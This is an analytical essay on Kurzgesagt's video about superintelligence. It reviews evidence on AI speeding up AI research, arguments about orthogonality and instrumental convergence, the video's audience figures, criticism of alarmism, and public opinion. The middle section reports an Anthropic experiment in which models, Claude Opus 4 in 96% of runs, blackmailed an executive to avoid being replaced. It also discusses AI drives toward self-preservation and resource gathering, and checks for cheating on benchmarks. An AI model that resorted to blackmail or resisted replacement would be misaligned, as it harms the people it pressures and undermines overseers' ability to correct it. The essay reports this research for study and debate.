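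Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated by AI once it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, judged that the company had already crossed this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

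So Taylor's modest claim has held up well. An explosion needs each speed-up to cause the next one many times over, so a doubling of speed is not yet an explosion. Thorstad explicitly allows for fast early growth, and one good year at one company is too short to refute him.

The TasteVal results are similarly ambiguous. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight research tasks, but on the other seven it matched the best human experts with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn found that this kind of efficiency had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results improved no faster than before, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout.

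Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so the lack of novelty has more to do with 40-hour research projects than with machines. A more serious limitation is that every task had a quick and reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested were about half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

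*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether AI agents can identify which experiments are worth running. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on recent papers and ranked them, and a separate program then attempted them all. The agents' top-ranked experiments were better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiment each agent had written down first.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that evidence of this kind is not enough. In a November debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years, in which AI would keep making much better use of a fixed stock of chips. Erdil does not expect full automation of work until about 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the experts who advised on the video, put the chance of such an explosion above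 50%. The two agreed that even the lower estimate called for serious plans, which seems right.

### From superintelligence to catastrophe

Taylor spends about forty seconds arguing that superintelligence could end humanity. He says that humans are the only animals that became smarter than all the others, and that "we have not been kind" to the less intelligent ones. A superintelligence might make humanity rich and safe, or it might "subvert civilization", and nobody would be able to stop it.

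The comparison with animals explains why people might lose. A squirrel has no say in whether a forest becomes a car park and could not understand the decision. But the comparison does not explain why a machine would want anything that harms us. Humans kill animals and clear their habitats for farmland because evolution made us need food, a need that nobody has to build into an AI. Humans also go to considerable expense to protect some animals, so greater intelligence does not determine how a species treats less intelligent ones.

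Researchers who take the danger seriously have filled this gap with two claims. The first is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, so people cannot assume that an intelligent machine will be kind.

The other claim is usually called *instrumental convergence*. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire the same "drives", such as protecting themselves, keeping their goals unchanged and gathering resources. A machine told to cure cancer cannot finish if someone switches it off, and it could finish sooner with more computers and money. Bostrom later used this idea to argue that a superintelligence could be dangerous without hating humans, because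 they might be in its way or using something it needed.

The main objection to the orthogonality thesis is that it concerns what is possible, not what companies are likely to build. Developers train models on human writing and then reward them for helpful behaviour, rather than picking their goals at random. Today's models mostly seem pleasant, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how reassuring that is. Pleasant behaviour in a system that people can still correct is some evidence of decent goals, but it is weaker evidence about how a successor would behave once nobody could correct it.

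Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to a machine that pursues one goal without limit. A system that stops once a job is good enough, or that values obeying instructions more than finishing the job, has much less reason to resist. Omohundro wrote that the drives would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them, and whether designers can do this is the problem of alignment.

Experiments suggest that they partly can. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic let sixteen leading models handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several competitors' models did so almost as often. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use, so the 96% doesn't predict how often models would do this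 outside the experiment. The result does show that a model can choose a harmful way to avoid replacement without anyone telling it to.

Jaffe and Sherburn's 2026 results are more encouraging, but they concern a much milder kind of misbehaviour. They checked whether models had broken the rules to get their scores, for instance by training on data reserved for testing. They found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models, and attributed this partly to their careful instructions and task design, which real work seldom has.

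Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, is not confident that such methods will be enough for superintelligence. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that better grading of models' work should help for the next few generations. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hoped AI systems would solve the problem during the explosion. He also wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft, and the video mentions no proposal of this kind.

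## Reach, reception and effect on public awareness

By about March 2025, seven months after its release, *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* had 8.26 million views on YouTube. That is a very large audience for a film about superintelligence, but ordinary for Kurzgesagt. A slightly older video about a deadly disease had 9.1 million views at the time, one about free will had 5.5 million, and a newer one about cannabis had already passed 10 million. OutlierKit, a YouTube analytics company, put the channel's lifetime average at 10.1 million views per video in November 2026. The studio's regular viewers were apparently about as willing to watch a video about AI as its other videos.

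Other channels that started with much smaller audiences have since matched the video's reach. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, launched the YouTube channel AI in Context in 2025. Its first long film, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", dramatises the "AI 2027" scenario. The nonprofit had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the film had passed 10 million by March 2026, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*. Rational Animations' *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025), an animated film closer to Kurzgesagt's in style, came out on 2 May 2025. The channel made it with ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

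| Video | Views | Counted in | What it asks of viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzgesagt | 8.26 million | about March 2025 | Nothing to do with AI policy; try the sponsor's courses |
| AI in Context | over 10 million | March 2026 | Follow links to careers advice, courses and campaigns |
| Rational Animations | about 1.4 million | later in 2025 | Support or join ControlAI |

### What viewers were asked to do

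Taylor ends by describing humanity running towards superintelligence, and doesn't suggest anything a worried viewer could do about it. In the video's description, Kurzgesagt links to Brilliant, its shop and Patreon, but not to any campaign or careers service.

A link under the AI video might not have achieved much. Kurzgesagt had put a link to an 80,000 Hours article under "The Last Human", an earlier film sponsored by Open Philanthropy that makes the case for caring about the far future. When that film had 4.2 million views, 3,134 people had clicked through to the article (0.07% of views), and 85 of them had subscribed to the 80,000 Hours newsletter. At the same click rate, a link under the AI video would have brought in about 6,000 readers by March 2025.

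In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations did far better with a video that focused almost entirely on urging viewers to email their political representatives through a tool that ControlAI had built. The video produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. The Rational Animations film had about eighteen times as many views but seems to have led to far fewer emails, so a film that tries to explain a whole subject is probably a poor way to get people to write to a politician.

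An open ending also helps keep a video's reputation separate from a campaign group's. One viewer who liked the Rational Animations film wished it had not been tied so closely to ControlAI, because the film's reputation now depends on the group's. Kurzgesagt already had critics who thought it was working for its funders, and a closing appeal for a campaign would have strengthened their argument.

### Counting viewer-minutes

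A view can last ten seconds or a quarter of an hour, which makes view counts a crude way to compare films. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a finer measure in 2025 for donors who want to know what their money buys. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, define it as

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*.

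*Qa* is the quality of the audience. It equals 1 for a random sample of humanity and rises if the viewers have more influence or are choosing a career. *Qf* is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average AI safety video by Robert Miles, who is one of Kurzgesagt's three advisers. If someone would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of a Miles video, its *Qf* is 0.5. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the person doing the calculation agrees with the message.

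The Kurzgesagt video lasts 16.7 minutes. Chen and Abramovitch assume that people watch 33% of a video on average, unless its maker supplies a better figure. With all three quality factors set to 1, the video's March 2025 count of 8.26 million views comes to 8.26 million × 16.7 × 0.33, or about 46 million viewer-minutes. They estimate that a dollar spent promoting a video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes, so buying that much attention would have cost around $5.7 million.

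In December 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its own film had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. That is 84 million viewer-minutes, almost twice the estimate for the Kurzgesagt video, which had a similar number of views. People watched only 29% of the film on average, but it is about twice as long as the Kurzgesagt video.

The measure counts exposure, and people don't learn at a constant rate, which matters especially for a video whose main subject comes near the end. If the average viewer watched 33%, they stopped after five and a half minutes, just before Taylor gets to self-learning machines. The intelligence explosion starts at 12:27. With an average of 5.5 minutes, at most 44% of viewers could have watched from the beginning to that point, even if everybody else had left in the first second, so the true share must be lower. Kurzgesagt may hold its audience better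 than most channels, but viewers still spent a good part of those 46 million minutes on earlier material, such as flatworms and chess.

Chen and Abramovitch acknowledge that the weights are also subjective. They rated Miles's audience at 12 and Rational Animations' at 4, partly because people working in AI safety kept telling them that Miles had influenced their careers. A creator they had ranked replied that Miles was simply there first. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could set *Qm* to −1, so that each additional viewer of the Kurzgesagt video would lower the total.

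The raw data can also be wrong, so the ranking is at best a rough guide. The same creator said that the original figures understated the watch time of his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs, and that correcting both raised his score from 18 to 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He also reported that people watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts.

80,000 Hours guesses that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. It says it lacks good data on who watches them or whether viewers behave differently afterwards.

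### The charge of fearmongering

In late 2025 a programmer who has worked in software since the 1980s released *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, accusing Kurzgesagt, the science channel SciShow and the science presenter Kyle Hill of spreading the AI industry's propaganda. The video's description lists "A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?" among those the programmer criticises. The programmer objects to the ideas that AI could wipe out humanity, that nobody can stop or regulate its development, and that it is unlike any earlier technology.

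He calls the extinction theory "unsupported nonsense", which goes too far. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They may be wrong, but it is reasonable for a science channel to report a worry that so many people in the field share. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the species, but Taylor does not claim that the danger is imminent. He describes a good outcome of superintelligence as well as a bad one, and calls his guesses about timing speculative.

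The complaint about inevitability is fairer. The studio removed the word "inevitable" from the script, but Taylor never mentions that governments could regulate AI or that companies could slow down. A viewer could easily conclude that there is nothing to decide.

Much of the response video is about ControlAI, which sponsored some of the criticised videos, including SciShow's, which had 1.8 million views by April 2026. But Brilliant sponsored Kurzgesagt's video, and the studio funding that critics usually object to came from Open Philanthropy. A user of the forum awful.systems who shared the response video and agreed with it still thought its maker was "too busy hunting for whoever is paying" the channels. The same user dated all the criticised videos to the past few months, but Kurzgesagt's was more than a year old by then and came before most of the paid campaign.

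That campaign has grown quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had funded 30 projects on AI safety through a programme for online creators that it started in 2025. ControlAI paid for videos on other people's channels because they reached far more viewers than its own. The videos on its own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

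The AI industry as a whole seems unlikely to want this publicity. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI attack AI safety campaigners as "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Kurzgesagt's advisers, told the Inquirer that campaigners are not raising the alarm to help the labs, though he thinks many are too close to AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

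YouTube gives creators an incentive to frighten people. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and then it got 10 million views. The title "Humanity's Final Invention?" is restrained by comparison, partly because it is phrased as a question.

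Viewers of the AI in Context film made similar complaints. Some found it alarmist or too speculative, and others said that language models only predict text and can never become superintelligent. These critics were a small minority, since 97.3% of those who rated the film liked it, but people who expect to dislike a film about superintelligence mostly don't click on it. Within the AI safety community, the writer Matt Reardon objected that the film tells a story without making an argument. Messinger and Floyd also felt that their first two films hadn't stated their main message directly, so they made a third to present the whole argument, which Kurzgesagt had tried to do in a single video.

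### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

The programmer also accuses technology bosses of wanting people to worry about a science-fiction apocalypse rather than about disinformation, unemployment and chatbots that harm children. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, makes a more careful version of this point in the Inquirer. Hickok believes that heavy funding of the opposing camps has polarised the debate at a time when the effects of AI on civil rights need more attention.

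Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in general were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

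This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It doesn't rebut Hickok's concern about policymakers, because a parliament has a limited number of days for hearings. Reading a headline is also much weaker exposure than watching a film.

Kurzgesagt's later work also does not fit the response video's accusation that the channel was doing the AI industry's publicity. In October 2025, shortly before that response came out, the studio released a video complaining about the harm AI slop was already doing. AI slop is the low-quality machine-made material that now floods the internet. The video was first titled "AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel" and later "AI Slop Is Destroying The Internet". FlowingData (2025), a data visualisation blog, summed up the concern as an internet on which nobody can tell real from fake. The studio said it would not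 use AI for research or writing, though its animators may use AI coding tools to speed up their work.

In August 2026 YouTube's system for suppressing low-quality AI content misclassified Kurzgesagt's hand-made animation as slop. Kotzer (2026) reports in *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop* that the studio had to take down a video about microscopic predators, which had been the channel's worst-performing upload since 2013. By December Kurzgesagt had made a video about people who use AI to imitate its style. The blog post *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (2026) describes such imitation as a problem for many artists with a recognisable look.

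The studio had also promised more videos about possible futures with AI. The most likely follow-up is "AI Just Crossed the Terrifying Line – Now What?", which OutlierKit describes as covering a jump in what AI can do. Nothing shows that Kurzgesagt meant it as a sequel. Its title is much more alarming than the 2024 video's. The newer video had 23 million views by November 2026, about two and a half times the channel's recent median and nearly three times the 2024 video's total after seven months.

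### Public opinion

Americans became much more worried about AI before the video came out. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was 51% in August 2024, the month the video came out, and 50% in June 2025.

People can worry about AI without worrying much about superintelligence. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. Existential risk is the danger at the end of Taylor's argument, and it ranked last even after a decade of campaigning and many millions of views. The finding is more believable because the group would presumably have preferred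 a different answer.

People seem to become more concerned about superintelligence when someone explains the risk to them. Wilson describes a pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more in favour of federal regulation. But the study was small and tested a written text rather than a video, and a change of mind just after reading may not last.

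Even an effect of that size would not show up in a national poll. OutlierKit estimates that about half of Kurzgesagt's audience is American, which would mean roughly 4.2 million American views by March 2025. If each came from a different adult, the video reached about 1.6% of the adult population. If it made 52% of them more concerned, the national figure would rise by 0.8 percentage points at most, while a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because some viewers watched twice, some are children, some were already worried, and most seem to have left before the part about superintelligence.

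To measure the video's effect, researchers would need to show it to a random half of a group and question everyone again some weeks later. Nobody appears to have done this for the Kurzgesagt video. The experiment would cost little compared with what funders now spend on such films.
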